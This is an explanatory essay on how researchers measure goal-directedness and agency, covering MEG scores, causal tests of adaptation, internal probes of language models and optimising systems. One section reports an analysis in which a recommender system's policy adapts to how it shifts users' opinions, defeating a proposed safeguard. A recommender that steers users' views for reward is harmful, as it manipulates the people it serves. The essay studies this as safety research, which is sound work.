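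1. List every average utility that a mouse could achieve. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability *p* averages 2*p* − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. We include all these levels because a mouse may be after the cheese without being very good at getting it.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies are our models of a mouse that wants cheese.
3. Choose the model that best predicts the real mouse, which here is the one that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
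4. Subtract the score for guessing. A coin toss gives each choice a probability of ½, and ln ½ = −0.69.

The MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, the unit of information when using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from this goal, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

The second step chooses the most random policy at each level to avoid adding assumptions to the hypothesis that are unrelated to the goal. For example, a mouse might always go to the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. This mouse also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, but its preference for the left has nothing to do with wanting cheese. It scores 0.19 too, even though someone who knew about the preference could predict its behaviour better.

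In general, for a system that makes several decisions,

MEG = the maximum over *q* of the average of Σ [ln *q*(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *q* is one of the models from step 2, *n* is the number of options at a decision, and we sum the terms over all decisions. At each decision, the model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β measures how rational the model is. When β is zero, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. For our mouse, β is ln 2, which gives weights of 2 for going towards the cheese and ½ for going away, or odds of four to one.

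When one decision affects the next, we calculate the models backwards from the last decision. A computer can then search for the best β by comparing the model with the real system, raising β if the system achieves more utility than the model and lowering it if the system achieves less. There is only one peak, so the search doesn't get stuck on a lower one.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed and not random. With a score of 0.19, one choice provides only weak evidence, but after 20 choices the evidence typically favours the cheese hypothesis over coin tossing by about 47 to one. For the perfect mouse, the figure is about a million to one. This partly answers Kenton and colleagues' worry about small sets of choices, because even a choice between two options provides useful evidence if the mouse makes it repeatedly.

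This measure doesn't distinguish a system that learned to pursue a goal from one that does so by accident. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. It can follow only four fixed rules: always go left, always go right, go to the cheese, or go away from it. If we wired up mechanical mice at random, about one in four would always go to the cheese and score 0.69, the same as a mouse that had learned to.

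### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

They proved that MEG has three properties.

- **The units of utility don't matter.** We can add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by any number except zero, and the score stays the same. This isn't true if we always use β = 1. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities would then improve the prediction score from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse and its preferences haven't changed.
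- **The score has a minimum and a maximum.** It is never below zero, which is the score for choosing completely at random. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one.
- **A system gets zero for any goal it cannot affect.** If nothing the mouse does changes whether it gets cheese, no model does better than random guessing.

The maximum score depends on the number of decisions and options, so we can't directly compare scores from different tasks to tell which system pursues its goal more strongly. The mouse can score at most 0.69, but a chess program that makes 40 moves with 30 options each could score up to 136.

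Because of the first property, multiplying every utility by −1 leaves the score unchanged, even though it turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it. So a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. In the formula, its β is minus infinity.

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental. A mouse could hardly avoid the cheese every time without responding to where the cheese is. They also describe a version that gives negative scores to policies that do worse than random. Measuring whether a system reaches its goals reliably requires that version, because without it a system that always fails can look perfectly goal-directed.

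MEG does allow for bad luck. If we put the ice back, so that the mouse slips a quarter of the time, a mouse that always heads for the cheese still scores 0.69, because MEG looks at what it chooses and not where it lands. The pedestrian is equally safe from the cargo door. But a mouse that wants cheese and chooses badly because it cannot plan a route gets a low score. (Another measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness, or GD, takes such limits on ability into account.)

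The rock has no options, so it scores zero. The thermostat can get the maximum, because MEG measures how well a goal fits, and two simple rules can fit a goal perfectly. Suppose the thermostat's goal is to keep the room close to 20 degrees, and heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone are always the better choices. Its rule is then the only optimal policy, so it scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

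### When nobody knows the goal

Sometimes we suspect that a system has a goal but don't know what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence what its users like. In such cases, they choose variables the goal might involve, calculate MEG for every utility function over those variables, and take the highest score. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are three kinds of utility function to try: the mouse wants cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

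The triviality problem returns if the variables include the system's own actions, because any policy that never chooses at random then gets the maximum score. For example, we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

Leaving actions out helps, but the score still depends heavily on which variables we include. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for any goal about cheese and 0.69 for the goal of ending up on the left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide. A low score may just mean that we didn't include the variables that the system's goal is about.

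They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then its score for tomorrow, with the best utility function we can choose, is at least as high as its score for next week. So we don't have to wait a week for evidence that the system has a goal. But we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether tomorrow's outcome is what the system wants or only a step towards something else.

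MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. A program starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses 1 for moving to any other square. Wind sometimes blows the program a square closer to the cliff.

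In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four, and measured an optimal policy each time:

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | MEG when searching for a goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was trying to reach it. This explains most of the fall in the middle column, but not the small rise at the end. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by chance, so it predicts the policy better than the actual reward does.

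The search can miss the best goal. In the top row, the actual reward scored 37.8, but the highest score the search found was 34.3. The search uses a neural network to represent the possible utility functions, and it can settle on one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A score for an unknown goal is therefore only a lower bound.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues replaced a growing share of the program's moves with random ones. As that share rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the MEG score fell from 2.4 to almost zero for the actual reward and from 26.1 to 0.09 for an unknown goal. They conclude that MEG falls as behaviour becomes less optimal, as it should.

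But the first pair of numbers is surprising. When one move in ten was random, some other utility function predicted the program's behaviour more than ten times as well as the reward it was built to pursue. This is probably because MEG's models make a mistake less often the more utility it loses, whereas this program moved at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Each random step near the edge therefore counts as evidence against the hypothesis that the program was trying not to fall. Orseau and colleagues instead assume that all mistakes are equally likely, which would have suited this program but not the beginner at chess. A measure of goal-directedness has to assume something about how systems make mistakes, and a system that makes them differently will get too low a score.

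These were small experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculations may be impractical for large problems. The calculations also require running different policies in the environment, so a recording of what the system did is not enough.

### Missing cheese, finer goals and other mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its examples are less of a problem for MEG than they seem.

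If the grid contains no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so Rajcic and Søgaard say we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering at random. They raise the same difficulty for a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move. MEG is zero in both cases, because neither the mouse nor the stone can affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that zero is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is only a problem if we read the score as a percentage of the maximum. If we read it as a measure of evidence, zero correctly means that we have learned nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese.

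In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is zero here, even if the causal model has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result may depend on how we draw the causal model, but every policy achieves the same utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is to choose each direction with equal probability. That is the only model we have for predicting the mouse's choice, and it does no better than chance.

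Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or be content to eat it later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If two goals imply the same actions in every situation we observe, no score based on predictions can separate them. MEG's results illustrate the problem, since with four goal squares it gave a higher score to a narrower goal than the one MacDermott and colleagues had set. Orseau and colleagues' weighting would at least favour the goal that is shorter to state, but MEG doesn't penalise complicated utility functions.

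In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice smell the same cheese and race for it. If one mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

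We can avoid some of this by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first one's environment. The calculation then works as before. But calculating MEG requires working out what the first mouse would achieve with other policies, and the second mouse might respond differently to those. This matters for the firm because its rivals may change their prices when it changes its own, so whether a price is good for profit depends on what we assume they would do.

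Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. MacDermott and colleagues could agree with most of this conclusion, since they say that the score depends on the chosen variables. But anyone who makes the same choices gets the same 0.19 for the same mouse, so the score is not purely subjective.

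### False beliefs

MEG can fail to detect a goal when the system has false beliefs. A mouse in a grid with no cheese may search every corner because it wrongly believes there is some. The goal of getting cheese explains this search well, but MEG for that goal is zero because it depends on what the mouse's choices can actually achieve.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) allow for false beliefs by letting the environment vary along with the goal. They imagine an observer who knows what a system would do after any sequence of inputs. The observer invents an environment that the system might believe it is in, and adds a signal that marks success but that the system cannot see. They call the environment and signal together a *teleo-environment*. If the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of at least one success there, the observer may describe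 the system as having those beliefs and that goal. For the searching mouse, one such environment has cheese hidden in a random corner.

This freedom brings back the triviality problem. McGregor and colleagues proved that every policy without random choices is the *only* optimal policy for some teleo-environment. The proof uses an imaginary world in which any action other than the one the system takes would make success impossible. So even a mouse that always turns left can be described as perfectly rational, if it believes that turning right would prevent it from ever reaching its goal. They suggest that this is a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to test for agency by looking at behaviour.

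They also show how the attributed beliefs should change as the system gets new information, with a slightly strange result. Suppose a spy wants at least one message to reach headquarters and never gets a reply. Her first radio message gets through nine times out of ten. If it did, the radio will work again. If it didn't, someone is jamming the radio and only a pigeon will get through. Her best second move is to send the pigeon, because a second message matters only if the first was jammed. She therefore acts as if she were sure that the radio was jammed, though it probably wasn't.

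McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating *value-laden filtering*. The system updates on what it observes and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet. A policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal for the updated beliefs. This can fail for systems with limited memory, whose best policy may involve choosing at random.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which beliefs and goals are consistent with a system's behaviour, but not which are worth attributing to it. Giving more weight to simpler explanations, as "Agents and Devices" does, might provide a way to choose. It would favour attributing to the mouse the belief that there is cheese in one of these corners over a belief in a world designed around every turn it takes.

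### Looking for goals inside the system

Behaviour leaves many goals possible, so some researchers have looked inside systems for further evidence.

Xu and Rivera start with a behavioural measure that compares two ways of generating a policy. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a utility function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. They ask how much more likely the second method is to produce a given policy than the first. This is hard to calculate directly, so they generate equal numbers of policies with each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from a utility function, the policy's goal-directedness is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a policy with *p* = 0.8 scores 4.

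They tried this in random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies that came from utility functions did this less often and tended to pass through states with more ways out.

To exclude convoluted goals, Xu and Rivera also consider *sparse* utility functions, which reward only a few states or actions. They expect a policy that does well on a sparse function to look further ahead, because the rewards may be many steps away. They then applied the idea to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one copy on every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of maths solutions, and other copies on only one or ten random tokens per solution. A classifier learned to distinguish these copies by their internal activity. On a different set of maths problems, it ranked them correctly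 from the sparsest training to the densest.

The result shows that training leaves traces inside a model that a classifier can recognise elsewhere. It's less clear that these are traces of goal-directedness. A model trained on one token per solution isn't obviously more goal-directed than one trained on every token, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that there is no agreed standard to check against. In the small environments, their classifiers also failed to separate sparse utility functions from ordinary ones.

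Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that systems with the same goal must have anything in common internally. Two systems may both seek cheese but work in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance.

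This is a reason not to expect too much from such classifiers, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera. They looked at what happens inside a network as it processes text, not at its raw weights, and all their networks were copies of the same model. Rajcic and Søgaard also make a more general argument. A mouse may look for cheese while representing only "something yellow". To learn from even a perfect reading of its brain that it is after cheese, we would also have to know what yellow things are around it.

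Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's plans for its next few moves.

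Comparing a model's moves with its internal map helps with the problem of false beliefs, because a move that is wrong on the real map may be sensible on the internal one. Arghal and colleagues found that the model's moves broadly fitted its internal map. An observer who saw only the moves would have counted some of the model's mistakes as evidence that it was not trying to reach the goal.

Arghal and colleagues' behavioural tests also show that how well a goal seems to predict a system's behaviour depends heavily on the environment we test it in. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the square every time, so the goal of reaching it explains everything the model did. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts,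 and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key about two thirds of the time. The first grid could not have revealed this attraction to keys, because a model whose only goal was to reach the square would also have fetched the key there.

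## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A language model that fetches a key to open a door should stop fetching it once the door has gone. We can test for this by changing what an action leads to and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...".

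If behaviour occurs because of what it tends to bring about, as Wright's analysis requires, then changing what it brings about should change the behaviour. The definition also fits Garrabrant's idea that an agent lets the future affect the past, since the likely results of a choice help to determine it. But the definition adds an experiment we could run, at least in principle, on a mouse, a program or a firm.

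### Changing an event and changing a rule

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green. If he learns that his new grass needs less water, he may water it less. If somebody replaces the grass overnight without telling him, he will keep watering as before, so we learn nothing about why he does it.

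Mr Jones can take the change he knows about into account when he chooses a policy, so Kenton and colleagues would call it a *pre-policy* intervention. The secret change is a *post-policy* intervention. Only pre-policy interventions test for agency, because even a perfectly rational agent cannot adapt to a change it cannot discover.

To represent this difference in a causal model, they use two kinds of variable. *Ordinary variables* describe what happens on one occasion. For the mouse on ice, they are its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable*, which says how its value depends on the ordinary variables that influence it:

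| Ordinary variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| The mouse's choice | The mouse's policy |
| Its position | How slippery the ice is |
| Whether it gets the cheese | How often the cheese is on each side |

Researchers who study causes often assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one doesn't change the others. This is reasonable for physical laws. Temperature falls with altitude in the same way in mountainous countries as in flat ones. But the mouse may change its policy when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues therefore allow arrows between mechanisms and look for agents by finding these arrows.

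Unlike a person, a mouse can't be told about a change, so it has to discover it. The experimenter could make the same change in every trial, wait until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then record what it does over many trials. Interfering in a single trial changes only an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no reason to alter its policy.

### Moving the cheese

Let *p* be the probability that the mouse lands where it chose to go, and *q* the probability that the cheese is on the right. Then:

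- going right succeeds with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
- going left succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Subtracting the chance for left from the chance for right gives (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so going right is better when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it. The top row of the table is the original example.

| *p* (lands where it chose) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Better choice |
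|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | Right |

A mouse that always went right but switches to the left when the cheese moves has adapted its policy. The third row is a harder test because the ice usually sends the mouse in the opposite direction to the one it chooses, so it has to head *away* from the cheese to reach it. A mouse that just runs towards the smell of cheese would pass the test in the second row and fail this one.

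In the last row, the cheese is on the right less often than before, but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that doesn't change its behavior may be acting sensibly. For a negative result to be informative, the experimenter has to change the world enough to make another policy better.

### Telling a goal from a means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but that doesn't tell us whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in a particular square. To find out, the experimenter can break the link between position and cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square would still respond to changes in the ice, but one that wants only cheese would stop responding, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

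The model includes no effects of getting the cheese, so the response to the cheese itself persists under this kind of test, and the method labels the cheese as the goal. If we added a variable for hunger, we might find that the cheese was also only a means.

Another check is to make the mouse's choice have no effect, by having the experimenter carry it to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse had been choosing in order to get the cheese, its choices should no longer depend on where the cheese usually is. But if the smell of cheese turned its legs automatically, they would keep turning. That response would not count as a decision, because it doesn't depend on having any effect.

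### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into three procedures:

1. **Find the arrows.** Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. After doing this for every pair, use the tests above to mark the arrows that run from a goal to a policy.
2. **Label the agents.** A marked arrow starts at the mechanism of a goal and ends at the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and goals that marked arrows connect belong to the same agent.
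3. **Work backwards.** Start with a diagram that already shows the decisions and goals, and calculate which mechanisms each policy ought to respond to.

The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so we have to check 30 ordered pairs. In the comments under Kenton and colleagues' online post introducing the work, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This seems too low for the first procedure as written. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the procedure may have to try every combination of values for the other variables.

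The main theorem concerns a situation that really is a game, with players who make decisions to achieve goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two procedures then recover exactly who decides what, and for the sake of which goal. They make five assumptions:

- Every agent chooses the best policy after every change, allowing for what the other agents will do.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
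- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.
- Every agent's decisions can affect its own goal, and no two agents share a goal.

They also prove that the second and third procedures undo each other, although one direction needs an extra condition. A modeller who believes a certain diagram is right can therefore work out what the experiments should show, and then check whether they do.

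The assumption of perfect choice is strong enough to exclude a mouse that heads for the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. With weaker assumptions, the procedures still find decisions if the model includes the goal or a step towards it and the system can respond to the changes. However, they may also mislabel other things as decisions.

The assumption that only decisions respond because of the effects they will have also limits the theorem. Under this assumption, the experiments will find any agents there are. But the proof takes for granted that everything that passes the test is an agent, so it will not persuade a sceptic who doubts this.

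The procedures can fail when two agents share a goal. Suppose a robot helps a person, and its goal is whatever the person wants. All the decisions connect to one goal, so the procedures identify only one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix in later work. But if everyone at a firm worked for its profit, it might be reasonable to count the firm as one agent.

### A recommender that seemed safe

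Kenton and colleagues use the method to correct an earlier diagram of a recommendation system. Critics worry that such systems push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. In 2021 Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others suggested a safeguard. Designers would reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks. The model would be based on the user's opinions *before* seeing the recommendation.

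In the 2021 diagram, an arrow runs from the recommendation to the user's later opinions, but none runs from those opinions to the reward. Changing users' opinions therefore did not seem to increase the system's reward.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer depends on where the system's predictions come from. Designers commonly train the predictor on data about past users, who clicked after recommendations had influenced them. If a video tended to draw those users into a subject and they then clicked more, the predictor would forecast more clicks from that video, and the system would recommend it more often.

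An arrow runs from the mechanism variable for people's opinions to the one for the predictor's click calculation, and another runs from there to the system's policy. If people started reacting to the video differently, designers would end up with a different predictor and the system would recommend different things. So its policy adapts to how it influences people, and we can't conclude that the proposal is safe.

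If the predictions came from some other procedure, these arrows might not exist and the original conclusion could be right. The 2021 diagram looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues therefore say we should trust such diagrams only when no mechanisms except policies respond to other mechanisms. They reasoned about the system and did not experiment on a real recommender.

### Which of the six cases adapt?

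| Case | What someone changes | Does the system adapt? | Would its makers have made it differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe gets wider | No | No, unless someone chose the rock to fit |
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No | Yes, with its rules reversed |
| Frozen chess program | Checkmate now loses the game | Usually not | Yes, by training it under the new rules |
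| Mouse | The cheese moves for many trials | Yes | Doesn't matter |
| Firm | Customers care more about price | Yes, if it finds out | Doesn't matter |
| Pedestrian | Crossing no longer leads to his friend | Yes, if he finds out | Doesn't matter |

The pedestrian's death doesn't count against him. He would have stayed on the kerb if he had known about the cargo door, but he had no way of knowing.

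Kenton and colleagues' definition distinguishes accidental success from learned success, which MEG cannot do. A mechanical mouse that goes to the cheese only because of lucky wiring would still head for it on ice that made the mouse slide the wrong way, so by this definition it is not an agent.

A chess program that works out its moves from a list of rules would adapt if someone gave it a new list, while one that has only learned to recognise good moves would go on playing for checkmate. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy *in general* isn't an agent, which allows for exceptions like the first program.

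The thermostat, which barely passed the consequence-based test, passes this one only when considered together with its designers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, but on the grounds that it only compares the temperature with its setting, without judging whether anything it senses is significant.

### Should we count the process that made it?

Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They consider this an important insight, though they admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient.

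This is plausible for trained programs. To find out what a frozen chess program's behaviour is for, it makes sense to change which outcomes its training rewards and see what kind of program results.

The drawback is that almost every manufactured object now counts as part of an agent. If people's backs were a different shape, carpenters would make different chairs, so the system made up of a chair and its carpenters adapts. But only the carpenters adapt, and we already knew they were agents.

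In a comment on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex, such as a knee jerk, counts as a policy. Everitt replied that humans would have had different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution. Similarly, he said, a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He wanted to distinguish these cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. He thought that humans would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but that ants probably wouldn't quite.

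Everitt's distinction is a good one, but it leaves some difficulties. People who worry about an AI system usually want to know what it will do after training has finished. A frozen chess program isn't an agent on its own, which means it won't adjust if its moves start to have different effects. But while the rules stay the same, it answers each new defence with a suitable attack, and it may pursue checkmate as skilfully as any agent. The creation process helps to explain where a system's goal comes from, but it is a poor reason to treat the finished system as harmless.

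### What counts as a mechanism?

The method requires someone to specify which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues, who developed MEG, object that the definition doesn't determine which ones are. Two of them, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on the paper they are criticizing.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and then moves. If we treat the position of the cheese as an ordinary fact that the mouse observes, the mouse has a single policy, "go to the cheese", which never changes, and the method finds no agent. If we instead label the position of the cheese as a mechanism and the mouse's direction as its policy, the policy changes whenever the cheese moves, and the method finds an agent. The causal model is essentially the same in both cases, and MEG gives the same score under either description.

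Carey raised this problem too, and Everitt pointed to the paper's appendix on repeated situations. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines. In each round, its choice and the payout are ordinary variables. The machines' payout rates and the program's way of choosing (its policy) carry over from round to round, so they are mechanisms. The payout in one round can affect how the program chooses in the next, so there is an arrow from the payout rates to the policy.

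This works well for experiments that someone can repeat. It is less helpful for one-time decisions, such as whether two firms should merge. It also assumes that policies change only between rounds, but a person may change policy mid-round after a single surprise.

The verdicts also depend on which ordinary variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a model with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. In this model, the blueprint counts as a decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we leave out the readings instead. Leaving out a variable would also change the verdict about a metal ball that someone steers with a hidden magnet. In a model without the person, the ball's movements adapt when their effects change, so they look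 like the ball's own decisions.

Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have two parts: a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that uses those estimates to choose an action. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. A coarser model contains one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton expects that a coarser model will rarely change whether there is any agent at all, though he has no proof. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), another framework based on interventions, also starts with an observer who chooses the boundary between the agent and its environment.

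### Adapting within a conversation

If developers freeze a language model's weights after training, the model may look like another frozen policy, which fails the test when considered apart from its training. But suppose a user tells the model that the command it has been using to save files now deletes them. If the model switches to another command, has it adapted its policy?

A language model can adapt within a conversation while its numbers stay fixed, by the standard Kenton and colleagues use when they treat the mouse and the slot-machine program as adapting. We could instead say that the model's policy covers everything it would do after every possible conversation. It would then always have had the policy of avoiding that command after being told that the command deletes files, so it hasn't adapted. But on this reading the mouse doesn't adapt either, because we could describe its brain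 as a fixed rule that takes the whole history of trials and gives the next choice. Nor does the slot-machine program, whose instructions may never change.

MacDermott and colleagues come close to this view in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They mention Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt through evolution, experience, planning, or learning from others. They place language models at the last and highest level, partly because people can teach them in a prompt.

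In Arghal and colleagues' experiment with the key, the model picked up the key much less often once the door was gone, even though nobody had retrained it. This is some evidence that its behaviour depended largely, though not completely, on what the key could do. However, the map showed whether there was a door, so the model may have learned in training to treat the two kinds of map differently, much as the thermostat has one rule for cold rooms and another for warm ones.

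A better test would use a change that training is unlikely to have covered. For instance, researchers could secretly reverse the controls, so that "left" moves the model right, and see whether it corrects itself after a few moves. They could then disconnect the controls and check that it stops adjusting. A model that passed would be an agent during that conversation by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it might have to relearn the controls in the next one.

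### Degrees of adaptation

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, while MEG gives a score, and that the discovery procedures are theoretical, while they could run MEG on a computer. Everitt addressed the complaint about practicality in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' post, where he said that the work is valuable mainly for clarifying concepts and that it hardly matters whether anyone can run the algorithms. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it weakens the claim to have found a way to discover agents from data.

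The yes-or-no verdict is easier to fix, because adaptation itself comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues suggest four ways to measure it:

- **Speed:** how long the system takes to adapt. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, but a species may need many generations to grow thicker fur.
- **Effectiveness:** how well it does after the change compared with before.
- **Robustness:** which changes in its environment it can handle.
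- **Retargetability:** which changes of goal it can handle.

If the cheese moves and our mouse needs 50 trials to switch sides, its adaptation is slow but fully effective, since it ends up succeeding 70 per cent of the time again. The thermostat is slightly retargetable, because we can turn the dial, but it isn't robust to a heater that starts cooling. Measuring speed also lets us avoid arguing about whether to include the thermostat's designers. We can say that its rules adapt over the years, as new models replace old ones, but stay fixed within each model.

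In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turned the definition into a property that comes in degrees, which they call *functional agency*. It requires a system to generate actions directed at some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt to keep up its performance when that relationship changes. The second condition is an addition, because Kenton and colleagues do not ask how a system adapts.

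Miehling and colleagues judge each system separately from its makers, so they conclude that the thermostat has no functional agency. A robotic gripper has some, because it adjusts its grip after failures. They say that a language model adapts through context without changing its weights, but that it learns only correlations between prompts and responses, the weakest kind of outcome model. This ranking is hard to apply to a language model that uses tools, because such a model can try an action and see what happens. They themselves argue that this kind of interaction can give a whole system abilities that its parts lack.

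Kenton and colleagues' approach also has an advantage that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations where it was calculated. Suppose the cheese always lies under a lamp. The goal of reaching the lamp then predicts the mouse's choices as well as the goal of getting the cheese, so both get the same score. If an experimenter moves the lamp but not the cheese, at most one of the two goals will still predict where the mouse goes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after changes like this might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that for future work.

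## Can a system pursue a goal and be bad at reaching it?

A mouse that runs after the cheese and ignores the lamp may still take a wrong turn and never reach the cheese. We would normally say that it wanted the cheese and failed to get it. MEG allows for some bad choices, but it still gives a low score to a mouse that cannot plan a route. Several well-known definitions allow for even less failure. They measure how reliably a system reaches an outcome, or how unlikely that outcome was, so they barely distinguish a mouse that always gets lost from one that never wanted cheese.

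### Systems that keep ending up in the same place

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint looks at whole physical systems, such as a building site together with its builders, rather than at agents. He calls a system an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states (its *basin of attraction*) to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. For example, if someone knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it, and the site still ends up with a house on it.

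Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, works out which direction makes the error smaller, and takes a small step that way, to 1.004. It repeats this until it reaches about 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer by a different series of steps. It wouldn't recover from every number, although Flint says it would. After −1 it would settle on the negative root, and after 100 its steps would be so large that the guess would never settle. This fits his more general point that a system reaches its target only from a limited set of states, called its basin.

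A ball in a valley is an optimising system too, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. A satellite isn't either, because it stays in whatever new orbit we push it into. Flint also excludes a bottle cap, because the water starts inside the bottle and so doesn't move from a larger set of states to a smaller one, and because a drop that escapes won't go back. The rock in the pipe fails to qualify for the same reasons.

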